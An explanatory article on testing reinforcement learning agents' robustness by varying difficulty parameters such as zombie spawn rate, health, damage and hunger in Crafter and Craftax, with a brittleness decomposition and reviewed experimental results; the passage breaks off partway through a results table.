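# Varying enemy spawn rates, health and damage to test how robust trained agents are

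## Difficulty parameters, sweeps and randomised training

A difficulty parameter is a number in a game's rules that makes the game harder or easier, such as how often monsters appear, how much health they have, how much damage they do or how fast the player's food runs down. Researchers use these parameters to study robustness, meaning how well an AI agent's learned way of playing works when the game changes. Some change a parameter after training to see whether the agent still copes. Others vary it during training so that the agent learns to handle more than one version of the game.

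The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of the game, which may be just the pixels on the screen, and selects an action. The game then advances one step and produces a number, the reward. In a survival game, the designer might award one point for the first drink of water and another for the first sword. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. These numbers are arbitrary at first, so the agent plays badly. The training algorithm runs the game many times and adjusts the numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

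An episode is one play-through, from the start until death, victory or a time limit, and the return is the total reward within it. Training algorithms often give later rewards less weight (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). Monsters appear at random and many policies act partly at random, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Researchers therefore compare expected returns, which they estimate by averaging over many episodes.

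### A game as a family of games

It helps to treat all the difficulty variants of a game as one family, although each is, strictly speaking, a different game. Each variant of a game with k difficulty parameters can be described by a vector of k multipliers, m = (m₁, m₂, …, mₖ), where each multiplier scales the original value of one parameter. The original game is (1, 1, …, 1), or **1** for short. If the parameters are spawn rate, monster health and monster damage, then (2, 1, 1) is the original game with the spawn rate doubled. How doubling a parameter affects play depends on the rule that uses it.

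Write π for a policy and J(π, m) for its expected return at setting m:

J(π, m) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last step, and E is the average over all randomness while policy π plays game m. Each score applies to one policy in one setting.

Samvelyan calls the adjustable settings a game's free parameters and writes V^θ(π) for the value of a policy π at setting θ. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) calls the setting the context, and allows versions of a game to differ in how they move from state to state, how they give reward, and where they start. The possible states and actions stay the same, so researchers can run an agent trained on the original game in any other version without changing its network. Of the 145 parameters in CARL, Benjamins and colleagues' benchmark library, 99% affect how the game moves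 from state to state and only 4% affect the reward. Monster health and damage also affect how the game moves from state to state, making the same points easier or harder to earn.

Some current environments expose these numbers as ordinary settings. *Craftax* (2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of the survival game Crafter that runs up to 250 times as fast as the original. According to the documentation for EnvPool's *Craftax*, a C++ version of the game, users can set the monsters' health and their chances of spawning. Other settings control the length of the day, the distance at which creatures vanish, and how many zombies, skeletons and cows may exist at once. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes a simulator of battles between two teams in which the researcher can specify every unit's health, speed and attack damage, the terrain, and the opponents' skill at the start of each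 episode. By default, a "farmer" has 60 health and deals 14 damage, while an "assassin" has 70 and deals 22.

### Testing a fixed agent and changing the training

A sweep keeps the policy and all other parameters fixed while moving one parameter through several values. Benjamins and colleagues ran one on Pendulum, a simple task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They trained an agent only at the default settings, then scaled each parameter in turn to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2 times its default, running ten test episodes at each value. The agent did about equally well whatever the starting angle or starting speed, but badly at several values of gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed and the simulation's time step. The task was hard when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times its default, then abruptly became easier. Performance changed more smoothly with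 pendulum length, and both very short and very long pendulums were hard. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the agent had no further training at the new values. Because they varied only one parameter at a time, they don't show how two changes act together.

Domain randomisation varies the same parameters during training. The algorithm draws m at random, usually afresh for each episode, and so favours a policy that does well on average over the draws. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses separate symbols for expected return at a fixed set of parameters and expected return over a distribution of them. The distinction matters when reading results because a sweep gives a score at each value, while an average over random settings can hide a sharp drop in performance at one end of the range.

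The range from which each parameter is drawn also matters. In TABX, Lee and colleagues trained separate groups of agents, varying only unit health for one, only speed for another and only attack damage for a third. The health group won markedly fewer of its test battles. Lee and colleagues attribute this to health spanning a much wider range of difficulty than the other two parameters. That is plausible, but win rates alone cannot show whether those agents played worse or faced battles that were harder to win.

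Researchers can also sweep an agent that had randomised training, and it then matters whether a test value lies inside the training range. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) set the early protocol for this in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each of six control tasks a version with fixed default parameters, a version with parameters drawn from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version with parameters drawn from beyond that range. They then trained and tested agents on every pairing of versions. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded in 78% of episodes when training and test both used the defaults, and in 71% when both used the random range. Their combined score for tests outside the training range was 48%.

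### Difficulty levels that move many numbers at once

Named difficulty levels look like settings of a single dial, but they seldom are. HASARD, a benchmark by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, consists of six tasks built on the engine of the shooting game Doom, each with three levels. In the task called Collateral Damage the agent stands still with a rocket launcher and must destroy moving hostile targets without killing the neutral units nearby. Between levels, all of the following change together:

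| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Target speed | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Neutral units | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Health of neutral units | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Distance from the agent | 256–456 | 400–600 | 544–744 |

Expressed as multiples of the Level 1 values, Level 3 is roughly the vector (0.5, 2, 1.5, 0.33, 1.8). An agent that did badly at Level 3 might be aiming behind the faster targets, misjudging the rocket's longer flight, or catching fragile bystanders in the blast, and its score would not be enough to tell which. Some levels also differ in ways that multipliers can't express. In Volcanic Venture, where the agent leaps between platforms above lava, the platforms are fixed at Level 1, change their layout at intervals at Level 2, and also move up and down at Level 3.

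Tomilin and colleagues wanted to keep the benchmark challenging as methods improve, and bundling changes suits that purpose. But it works poorly for finding out which change an agent cannot handle.

### Splitting a drop in score

A harder setting may lower the best return that even an optimal agent can earn, and in extreme cases the task becomes impossible, as Benjamins and colleagues warn about their own sweep. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is brittle. Suppose an agent averages 18 points in the original game and 9 when the number of zombies doubles. Perhaps no agent could do much better than 9 with that many zombies.

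Difficulty can have a large effect on returns. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with PPO at each level of Collateral Damage, and the average returns were 78.6, 53.6 and 34.9. Each agent was tested on the level it had trained on, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the fall. A harder level does not always lower the score, however. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent earns reward for descending into a cave, PPO's return rose from 243 at Level 1 to 487 at Level 3, probably because the footholds are further apart in depth at the higher levels and plain PPO ignores the damage from falling.

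A little algebra separates the two effects. Let J\*(m) be the best expected return that any policy could attain at setting m, and let R(m) be the agent's shortfall from it:

R(m) = J\*(m) − J(π, m)

Samvelyan uses the standard name for this shortfall, regret; Benjamins and colleagues average it over settings and call the result the optimality gap. Turning the definition round gives J(π, m) = J\*(m) − R(m). Put that in for both settings and the drop from the original game to setting m becomes:

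J(π, **1**) − J(π, m) = [J\*(**1**) − R(**1**)] − [J\*(m) − R(m)]

= [J\*(**1**) − J\*(m)] + [R(m) − R(**1**)]

The bracket with the two J\* terms is the amount by which the game itself became harder, which does not depend on the agent under test. The bracket with the two R terms is the growth in the agent's shortfall. This growth is brittleness, the loss beyond what the changed game makes unavoidable. The identity is exact and holds for any game, but a sweep measures only the left-hand side.

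The sweep alone can't show how much of the agent's drop from 18 to 9 is due to brittleness, because that depends on the best possible score in each version of the game. If the best possible score in the original game is 20, the agent is 2 points short there. If the best possible score with doubled zombies is 11, the agent is still 2 points short, so the harder game accounts for all 9 lost points and the agent is not brittle at all. If it is 18 instead, the agent is 9 points short, so the harder game accounts for 2 of the lost points and brittleness for the other 7.

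Brittleness in this sense can be negative. If no policy can score more than 1 with ten times the zombies, and the agent scores 1, then the agent has lost 17 points while the best possible score has fallen by 19, so brittleness is −2. This is a floor effect: the agent has not become more robust, but its score is so low that there is no room left for a shortfall.

### The retrained reference

The identity requires J\*(m), the best attainable score at setting m, which researchers almost never know. Samvelyan notes that exact regret generally cannot be computed because the optimal policies are unknown. Researchers usually follow the approach Benjamins and colleagues describe, training a separate agent (a retrained reference) at each setting and treating its score as the best attainable there. If the agent under test serves as its own reference in the original game, brittleness at m is the retrained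 agent's score at m minus the original agent's score at m. For example, if doubling the zombies lowers the original agent's score from 18 to 9, and an agent retrained with doubled zombies scores 17, then 8 of the 9 lost points are brittleness.

This requires a full training run for every setting in the sweep, which is one reason the speed of the newer environments matters. It also gives only an estimate. Even in unmodified Craftax-Classic, PPO agents trained for a billion steps averaged 90% of the optimal reward, so using them as the reference would understate the best achievable reward.

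An imperfect reference tends to make the brittleness estimate too low. Let e(m) be the amount by which the reference falls short of J\*(m). True brittleness then equals estimated brittleness plus e(m) − e(**1**). The errors cancel if the reference is equally imperfect at both settings. But harder settings tend to be harder to learn, which makes e(m) larger than e(**1**), and the estimate then counts the effect of poor training at the hard setting as difficulty in the game.

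In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent for 300 million steps directly on Level 3 of Remedy Rush, a task about collecting health items. They trained a second agent for the same number of steps, divided equally among Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Both used a variant of PPO that limits unsafe behaviour to a budget, and both stayed within it. At Level 3, the first agent's return was 6.7 and the second's was 18.8. If the first agent had been used to estimate the best attainable score, the estimate would have been about a third of what the second agent achieved. The gap was smaller in Collateral Damage, where the returns were 11.5 and 15.3.

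A different problem makes agents look more brittle than they are. A reference agent trained at setting m has a policy fitted to that setting, whereas the agent under test isn't told that the setting has changed. Benjamins and colleagues prove that if the best action in some state differs between two settings, a policy that reacts only to the state cannot be optimal in both. They also tested this on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, comparing an agent trained on 64 pole lengths, without being told which it had, with specialists trained on one length each. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished around 40% fewer episodes. Part of the brittleness calculated from the identity may therefore be a loss that no single agent could avoid without some way of telling which setting it was in.

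## How spawn, health, damage and decay multipliers change a game

Doubling a monster's health and doubling its damage change a game in different ways and by different amounts, even though the multiplier is the same. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a small game like Crafter, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive.

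### The rules of Crafter and Craftax

Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, and mountains that contain caves. In each episode, the agent earns one point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as drinking water, eating a cow, defeating a zombie or making an iron pickaxe. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered. The episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

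Besides health, the player has food, water and rest levels that fall steadily. It restores them by eating, drinking and sleeping. If any of the three reaches zero, health starts to drain. Zombies roam the grassland and attack at close range. More of them appear at night, when the agent's view also becomes narrower and noisier. Skeletons live in caves and shoot arrows. Cows wander harmlessly and provide food. The player can fight bare-handed, but a sword adds a lot of damage, according to the rules in *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game.

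Craftax, the faster successor, starts on a surface level with nearly the same rules, and the constants below are for that level. *Craftax* gives creature health, creature damage and the population limits. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives the food value of a cow. The other rules come from *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026).

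| Rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Player's health, food, water and rest | 9 each at the start, also the maximum |
| Zombie | 5 health, 2 damage |
| Skeleton | 3 health, 2 damage |
| Cow | 3 health; eating it restores up to 6 food |
| Zombie's pause after a blow | 5 steps |
| Damage to a sleeping player | 2.5 times the usual |
| Loss of one food point | every 26 steps |
| Loss of one water point | every 21 steps |
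| Loss of one rest point | every 31 waking steps |
| Health while all needs are met | +1 every 26 steps |
| Health while any need is at zero | −1 every 16 steps |
| Most zombies, cows and skeletons at once | 3, 3 and 2 |

Mitsides and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes easier and harder versions of Craftax for an agent to train on, using multipliers for spawning, health, damage and decay. The health multiplier applies to every creature, so making zombies tougher also makes cows tougher. The damage multiplier covers arrows as well as blows, and a single "needs" multiplier speeds up hunger, thirst and tiredness together. Only spawning has separate multipliers for harmless creatures, close-range attackers and archers.

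### Enemy health

If a creature starts with health h and each of the player's blows deals d points, then after a change by multiplier m:

blows to kill = ⌈m × h / d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, because the player cannot land part of a blow. Suppose a zombie has 5 health and each blow deals 2 damage. In the original game, 5 / 2 = 2.5, so killing it takes three blows. Two blows deal 4 damage and three deal 6, so the fight still takes three blows at any health multiplier above 0.8 and up to 1.2.

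A stronger weapon changes the multipliers at which killing a zombie takes an extra blow. If a blow deals 5 points, one is enough at multipliers up to 1, and two are enough above 1 and up to 2. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.01 therefore doubles the number of blows, and raising it further to 2 adds none. So when an agent scores the same at two neighbouring values in a sweep, the reason may be that the fights were identical. Agents use several weapons during an episode, which smooths the average curve somewhat.

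Extra health matters because it makes fights longer. When the agent deals 2 points per blow, doubling a zombie's health lengthens the fight from three blows to five, which roughly fits within the zombie's pause between its own blows. Tripling it lengthens the fight to eight blows and gives the zombie time to strike again, so the harm from extra health depends partly on how hard the zombie hits. The agent can compensate with a better weapon. If it deals 5 points per blow, it kills a double-health zombie in two blows, one fewer than it needs with 2-point blows in the original game.

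### Enemy damage

The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. If the player has health H and a zombie normally deals a points:

blows to die = ⌈H / (m × a)⌉

With H = 9 and a = 2, an awake and unarmoured player dies on the fifth blow in the original game. Death still takes five blows at any damage multiplier from 0.9 up to, but not including, 1.125. It takes three blows from 1.5 up to 2.25, two from 2.25 up to 4.5, and one at 4.5. A sweep that tested 1.5 and 2 would therefore find no difference in how many blows a fully healthy player survives.

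If that player is asleep, a blow deals 2 × 2.5 × m = 5m points of damage and wakes the player. At m = 1.5 the damage is 7.5, so the player wakes up badly hurt but alive. At m = 2 the damage is 10 and the player dies. An agent that sleeps in the open may survive below the threshold of m = 1.8 and die in its sleep above it, even though its waking fights have not changed.

The formula leaves out healing, which matters most when enemies hit weakly. At m = 0.5 each blow deals one point of damage, and nine blows take at least 40 steps to land. The player may recover a point or two in that time and so survive ten or eleven blows instead of nine. The damage multiplier also affects the reward directly. An ordinary zombie blow reduces it by 0.2, and a doubled one by 0.4. These losses are small compared with the reward for an achievement, and the agent regains them as its health recovers.

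### Spawn rate

Let s be the chance that a new zombie appears in one step, and u the chance that any particular zombie disappears in that step. With n zombies around, the game adds m × s zombies per step on average and loses u × n. The number settles where the two are equal:

n = m × s / u

In Craftax, a zombie disappears when the player kills it or is too far away, so the agent's own behaviour affects u. An agent that keeps walking leaves more zombies behind than one that stays in one place to gather wood.

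Doubling s doubles n only while there is room for more zombies. Craftax stops adding them once three exist. Suppose s / u is 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The simple formula gives 1.5 zombies in the original game, 3 at double the spawn rate and 4.5 at triple, which the limit cuts back to 3. Even these figures are too high, because numbers fluctuate and any zombie that would have arrived while three were present is lost. If zombies come and go independently, a standard result from queueing theory gives the long-run average. Writing x for m × s / u:

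average number = x × (1 − B), where B = (x³/6) / (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

B is the share of time when all three places are full. The average number of zombies is 1.30 in the original game, 1.96 at double the spawn rate and 2.28 at triple, so tripling the spawn rate raises the average by only 76%.

The limit has the most effect at night. In Craftax, the chance of a zombie appearing rises with the square of the darkness, and the multiplier scales the day and night chances equally. If s / u were 1 by day and 4 by night, doubling the spawn rate would increase the average number of zombies by 68% during the day but only 18% at night. Raising the limit, which is an ordinary setting in EnvPool's version of the game, would be a better way to make nights more dangerous.

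Crafter instead steers the number of zombies in each region of the map towards a target, adding one with probability 0.3 or removing one with probability 0.4, according to the appendix of *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026). The paper's zombie-frequency setting scales the target and both probabilities. Doubling both probabilities leaves their ratio unchanged, so the increase in zombies comes from the larger target.

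A lower spawn rate does not always raise the score. At m = 0 there are no zombies to defeat, so one of the 22 achievements becomes impossible. For cows, a higher multiplier makes the game easier because it provides more food.

### Resource decay

Suppose the player loses one unit of food every T steps, a meal restores r units, and finding a meal takes c steps. At multiplier m a unit lasts T / m steps, so a meal lasts r × T / m steps. The share of its time that the player must spend looking for food is:

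share = m × c / (r × T)

A cow restores 6 units of food, and T is close to 25, so one cow lasts about 150 steps. If finding and killing a cow takes 30 steps, the player spends 30 / 150, or 20%, of its time getting food. That share rises to 40% at m = 2 and 100% at m = 5, where the player has no time left to drink or sleep and cannot survive for long.

Unlike the two combat formulas, this one has no wide flat stretches, because every increase in m takes time away from something else. The formula also assumes no food goes to waste. A player with 7 of 9 food units gains only 2 from eating a cow, so eating early to be safe raises the share.

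The true limit is well below 5, because the needs multiplier speeds up thirst and tiredness too. Pappalardo and colleagues report that each drink restores one unit of water. If the walk to a lake takes 20 steps and the player then drinks eight times, it spends 28 steps getting water that lasts about 160 steps, or 17.5% of its time. (Mitsides and colleagues say one drink refills the whole supply, which would make it 13%. The walk takes up most of that time either way.) Food and water together then take 37.5% of the player's time in the original game and all of it at m = 2.7. Sleep takes roughly another quarter of all steps in the original game, if a point of rest takes about 11 steps of sleep to recover. The limit falls to about 2 when we include sleep and allow for hunger and thirst building up half as fast during it.

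Passing the limit does not kill the player immediately. In the original game, a player that never drinks runs out of water after 9 × 21 = 189 steps and then loses its nine health points over another 144, so it can live for about 333 steps. When needs run three times as fast, the water lasts 63 steps. Health loss has its own multiplier and still takes 144 steps, for a total of 207. An agent can earn several of the easier achievements in that time. Because each achievement gives a reward only once per episode, the agent's return may fall much less than its chance of survival.

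### Equal multipliers are not equal difficulty

The table compares the four calculations, using 2-point blows against zombies, a fully healthy and awake player, s / u = 1.5 and the 30-step search for a cow. The food column counts only hunger.

| Multiplier | Blows to kill a zombie | Zombie blows to kill the player | Average number of zombies | Time spent finding food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 0.72 | 10% |
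| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.30 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.69 | 30% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.96 | 40% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2.28 | 60% |

Going from 1.5 to 2 has no effect in the damage column. The same change in the health multiplier adds one blow to each fight, in the spawn multiplier it raises the number of zombies by about a sixth, and in the needs multiplier it takes another tenth of the player's time for food. Going from 2 to 3 adds three blows to each fight but only about a third of a zombie. So if an agent lost twice as many points when the needs multiplier doubled as when zombie health doubled, it would not necessarily be twice as brittle about food. A fair comparison needs a separate reference agent retrained under each change.

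The columns also test different skills. Enemies with more health test fighting, and favor an agent that makes a good sword before seeking them out. Higher damage and more frequent spawning make it more important to avoid fights, especially by finding somewhere safe to sleep. Hafner trained an agent for 50 million steps with DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns its own model of the game. The agent learned to hide from zombies in caves, and even to dig its own caves and close the entrances with stones. Raising zombie damage from 2 points to 6 makes little difference to an agent behind a stone wall.

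Faster hunger tests planning, which a better sword can't replace. The same agent sometimes planted many saplings, defended them and ate the crop. In Craftax, a sapling takes 600 steps to ripen and restores 4 units of food. The player loses about 23 units in that time, so living on crops alone takes about six plants. Doubling the hunger rate (m = 2) raises that to about twelve, and the player must plant them hundreds of steps before it gets hungry.

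### What the agent can see and what it must infer

None of these multipliers appears on the screen. Crafter's image shows the cells around the player, nine across and seven down, with the player's health, food, water, rest and belongings below them. Craftax can supply the same information as a list of numbers, which includes the type of creature on each visible cell. Neither format shows how much health a creature has left, so a zombie with triple health looks exactly like an ordinary one.

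The agent can still learn about a change from its effects, but some appear sooner than others. Doubled damage shows after one blow, when the player's health falls by 4 instead of 2. Higher enemy health takes longer to notice. With 2-point blows, the first sign that a zombie has double health is that it survives the third blow, so an agent that runs away after two won't find out. At a health multiplier of 1.2, the zombie still dies on the third blow, so the agent sees no difference.

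Faster hunger takes dozens of steps to notice, because the food level drops every 13 steps instead of every 26. A change in the spawn rate is even harder to detect. In the example above, three zombies are present 13% of the time in the original game and 35% of the time at double the spawn rate. Seeing three at once is therefore only weak evidence of a change, even for an agent that could see every zombie. Craftax also creates zombies more than nine cells from the player, so the agent usually doesn't see them appear.

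All of these inferences require memory. A policy that uses only the current observation cannot tell from a health of 5 whether the player has taken two ordinary blows or one with doubled damage. It also cannot count its own blows or time the fall in its food level. Some agents have a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and could in principle do all three. But training only in the original game does little to encourage this, since the multipliers never change there.

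An agent may also cope without working out what has changed. One that keeps striking while a zombie is in front of it will kill a tougher zombie without counting hits, though starting the fight may be unwise. One that looks for food whenever it has two units left will eat more often when hunger speeds up, but its safety margin shrinks. Two units last 52 steps in the original game, more than enough for a 30-step search, but only 18 steps at m = 3. The agent then spends the last 12 steps of each search with no food, and the player recovers no health during that time.

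With agents built on language models, researchers can choose whether to tell the agent about the change. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reproduces the written guide given to agents in *ALEM*, a cooperative survival game with rules much like Craftax's. According to the guide, players lose a point of food, drink and energy roughly every 20 to 30 steps. If an experimenter doubles this rate and updates the guide, the test measures whether the agent can plan with a number it has read. If the experimenter leaves the guide unchanged, the test measures whether the agent can notice that its instructions are wrong.

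## Crafter with more or fewer zombies and resources

Researchers have varied the number of zombies in Crafter in two ways. In a 2026 experiment, agents trained from scratch at each zombie level and were tested at that same level. A 2022 experiment was instead a zero-shot test, in which agents trained with one set of object counts and were tested with another, without further training.

### Learning with no zombies, the normal number and twice as many

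The 2026 experiment is part of *Better, Faster, Stronger*, which compares ways for an agent built on a language model to learn from its past games. The agent uses GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which reads a text description of its surroundings and plays by calling functions such as "move north". The model's weights never change, so the agent stores what it learns as text or program code that it can use in later games.

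With OPO (online prompt optimisation), a language model reads the recent transcripts after each batch of games and rewrites the agent's prose instructions. With Voyager, a method first built for Minecraft, the agent sets itself intermediate goals and writes functions to reach them, such as one that collects a log. It can add functions to its library but cannot edit or delete them. SpeedRunner, the paper's own method, also builds a library of functions, but uses a coding agent to maintain it. The coding agent can search the records of all past games, run its own analyses on them, and add, rewrite or delete functions. The baseline, ReAct, has only the basic actions and learns nothing between games.

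The researchers ran OPO, Voyager and SpeedRunner at 0, 1 and 2 times the normal zombie frequency. Each run consisted of 200 training games, with an update after every ten, and a test on 30 worlds not used in training. They did three runs per setting and gave every method the same worlds. A game ended at death or after 2,000 actions, a fifth of Crafter's usual limit. The score is the share of the 22 achievements that the agent unlocked.

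SpeedRunner beat ReAct at all three zombie frequencies. OPO helped when there was little randomness, but its benefit collapsed once zombies were frequent enough. Voyager followed a similar pattern and did worse than ReAct at both the normal and the doubled frequency. All scores were low, with every method below 30% at the normal frequency. Voyager's 14.7% there is about three achievements per game. With no zombies to defeat, the highest possible score falls by 4.5 percentage points, so a fair baseline must use the same zombie frequency. The test at the start of each run, before any learning, provides this baseline.

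The researchers also examined the code that the two library methods had written:

| Method | Zombie frequency | Functions in the library | Longest chain of functions calling one another | Functions that mention creatures or combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 0 | 1,368 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Voyager | 1 | 1,077 | 5.7 | 2.9% |
| Voyager | 2 | 590 | 9 | 11.5% |
| SpeedRunner | 0 | 25 | 6 | 24.0% |
| SpeedRunner | 1 | 22 | 8.7 | 31.5% |
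| SpeedRunner | 2 | 32 | 10 | 53.1% |

At double frequency, about 17 of SpeedRunner's 32 functions dealt with creatures or combat. Eleven of those were existing gathering and movement routines to which the coding agent had added an option to fight. Voyager could not edit its old functions, so it wrote new ones for particular encounters, such as collecting a log while avoiding a zombie to the east. This difference is a plausible reason for SpeedRunner's advantage.

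The table is easy to over-interpret, though. Almost a quarter of SpeedRunner's functions mention creatures or combat even with no zombies in the game, because skeletons and cows remain. Voyager's three libraries at the normal frequency had 615, 909 and 1,707 functions, so the fall from 1,368 to 590 could be chance. The rows for 0 and 2 appear to describe one library each, since 53.1% matches 17 out of 32 and 24.0% matches 6 out of 25.

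Voyager may have done poorly because its library grew too large for the model to use. To test this, the researchers took one normal-frequency run and varied how many of the newest functions the agent could see. It scored 17.3% with no library and 15.3% with all 909 functions. In between, it scored 12.4% with the newest 50, about 13.0% with either 100 or 200, 17.4% with 400 and 12.7% with 800. They conclude that the library's content matters more than its size. But the score fell by almost five points between 400 and 800 functions for no apparent reason, so the two-point gap between the full library and none could easily be noise too.

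The ranking of the methods may also depend on the model. At the normal zombie frequency, OPO did significantly better than SpeedRunner when the researchers switched to Google's Gemini-3-Flash. SpeedRunner's code had replaced 94% of that model's calls by the end of training, and the researchers suggest this made the agent too rigid for a game with random events. They tested the other zombie frequencies only with GPT-5.4-mini.

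### What "twice the zombies" changes

The experiment has a single setting, f, but f enters the game in several places. In the source code of Hafner (2021), the regions that Crafter steers towards a target number of zombies are 12 by 12 cells. The game checks each one every tenth step, and adds zombies only where there is enough grass. The target depends on daylight, L, which runs from 0 at the darkest point of the night to 1 at the brightest point of the day. With the changes that *Better, Faster, Stronger* describes, the rules become:

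target = ⌊f × (3.5 − 3L)⌋

chance of adding a zombie = min(1, 0.3f)

chance of removing a zombie = min(1, 0.4f)

The brackets in the first line mean rounding down. The formula assumes the researchers scaled the target before the game rounded it, which is the simplest way to make the change. The table adds f = 3 to show what happens beyond the range they tested.

| Quantity | f = 0 | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
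|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombies at the start | none | normal | normal | normal |
| Chance of adding one | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of removing one | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 (capped) |
| Target at full daylight (L = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target at half light (L = 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Target at night (L = 0.1) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Doubling f doubles the target at night. But in bright daylight the normal target is zero, so no zombies appear and the game removes those left from the night. This safe period lasts more than a third of each 300-step day. At f = 2 the daytime target is one zombie per region, so there is no safe period. An agent that does worse at f = 2 may be struggling with more dangerous nights, or it may have relied on gathering wood safely during the day.

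Zombies also appear and disappear faster. When a region is one zombie short, a new one takes about 33 steps to appear in the normal game and about 17 at f = 2. The researchers changed the starting number of zombies only at f = 0, where they removed them all before the first step, so it does not double at f = 2.

The caps have no effect on the three levels tested. The chance of removing a zombie reaches its cap of 1 at f = 2.5, and the chance of adding one reaches it at f = 3.33. Between those values, zombies appear faster as f rises but do not disappear faster. Above 3.33, only the target keeps growing. A sweep of f from 1 to 5 would therefore change the game differently below 2.5, between 2.5 and 3.33, and above 3.33.

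### Training with one set of counts and testing with another

The older experiment changed resources as well as enemies. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, introduced a set of Crafter variants called CrafterOODnum, where OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The variants have these numbers of objects:

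| Variant | Trees | Coal | Cows | Zombies | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ×4 | 764 | 206 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Easy ×2 | 380 | 102 | 46 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Default | 189 | 50 | 26 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Hard ×2 | 95 | 27 | 13 | 33 | 19 |
| Hard ×4 | 52 | 12.5 | 6 | 60 | 38 |
| Mix ×4 | 764 | 206 | 100 | 60 | 38 |

Despite its name, Mix is a single variant with four times as much of everything. No agent trained on a mixture of variants, so training did not use domain randomisation.

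The researchers trained six kinds of agent with PPO, each in ten runs of a million steps. PPO-CNN uses a standard image network, and PPO-SPCNN uses a much larger one that keeps the image at full resolution. LSTM-CNN and LSTM-SPCNN add memory to these two networks. The object-centric agents, OC-SA and OC-CA, divide the image into patches, which can line up with objects in Crafter, and learn which patches to attend to.

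They measured performance with the Crafter score, which combines the success rates of all 22 achievements. If the agent unlocks achievement i in sᵢ percent of its episodes, the score is:

S = exp[(ln(1 + s₁) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)) / 22] − 1

The logarithm gives rare achievements a lot of weight. Raising one success rate from 0% to 1% adds as much as raising it from 49% to 99%. Each cell in the results below gives the score on the training variant, then on the test variant.

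| Trained on, tested on | PPO-CNN | PPO-SPCNN | LSTM-CNN | LSTM-SPCNN | OC-SA | OC-CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ×2, Default | 12.4, 10.4 | 13.7, 12.1 | 14.2, 11.5 | 13.3, 11.4 | 15.0, 13.0 | 13.7, 11.7 |
| Easy ×4, Default | 13.1, 8.8 | 14.5, 9.8 | 15.1, 9.1 | 15.0, 9.8 | 18.6, 12.8 | 13.7, 8.8 |
| Mix ×4, Default | 13.4, 9.2 | 13.9, 10.2 | 13.0, 9.0 | 14.7, 10.5 | 15.5, 10.6 | 14.7, 9.4 |
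| Default, Mix ×4 | 10.2, 11.2 | 11.5, 12.3 | 10.7, 11.6 | 12.1, 12.2 | 11.3, 12.6 | 10.2, 10.3 |
| Default, Easy ×2 | 10.3, 10.9 | 11.2, 13.7 | 10.9, 12.8 | 12.0, 12.9 | 11.1, 11.4 | 10.1, 10.1 |
| Default, Easy ×4 | 10.3, 11.3 | 11.2, 12.5 | 10.6, 12.8 | 11.8, 11.9 | 11.5, 12.9 | 10.1, 9.9 |
| Easy ×2, Hard ×2 | 11.7, 8.0 | 13.3, 8.1 | 13.7, 7.6 | 13.4, 9.2 | 15.4, 10.5 | 12.8, 7.1 |
| Easy ×4, Hard ×4 | 14.6, 3.0 | 15.4, 3.3 | 15.5, 3.0 | 15.3, 3.4 | 17.8, 4.9 | 15.2, 4.2 |

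OC-SA had the best test score in every row except Default to Easy ×2, where PPO-SPCNN did best. All six agents did better on Default after training on Easy ×2 than after training on either of the other two variants.

### How much of the change was brittleness

Some agents trained on Default, Easy and Mix, so their scores can serve as retrained references for the others. The table shows brittleness, which is the reference score minus the tested agent's score. Where the same kind of agent trained on a variant more than once, the reference is the average of its training scores.

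| Trained on, tested on | PPO-CNN | PPO-SPCNN | LSTM-CNN | LSTM-SPCNN | OC-SA | OC-CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ×2, Default | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| Easy ×4, Default | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −1.5 | 1.3 |
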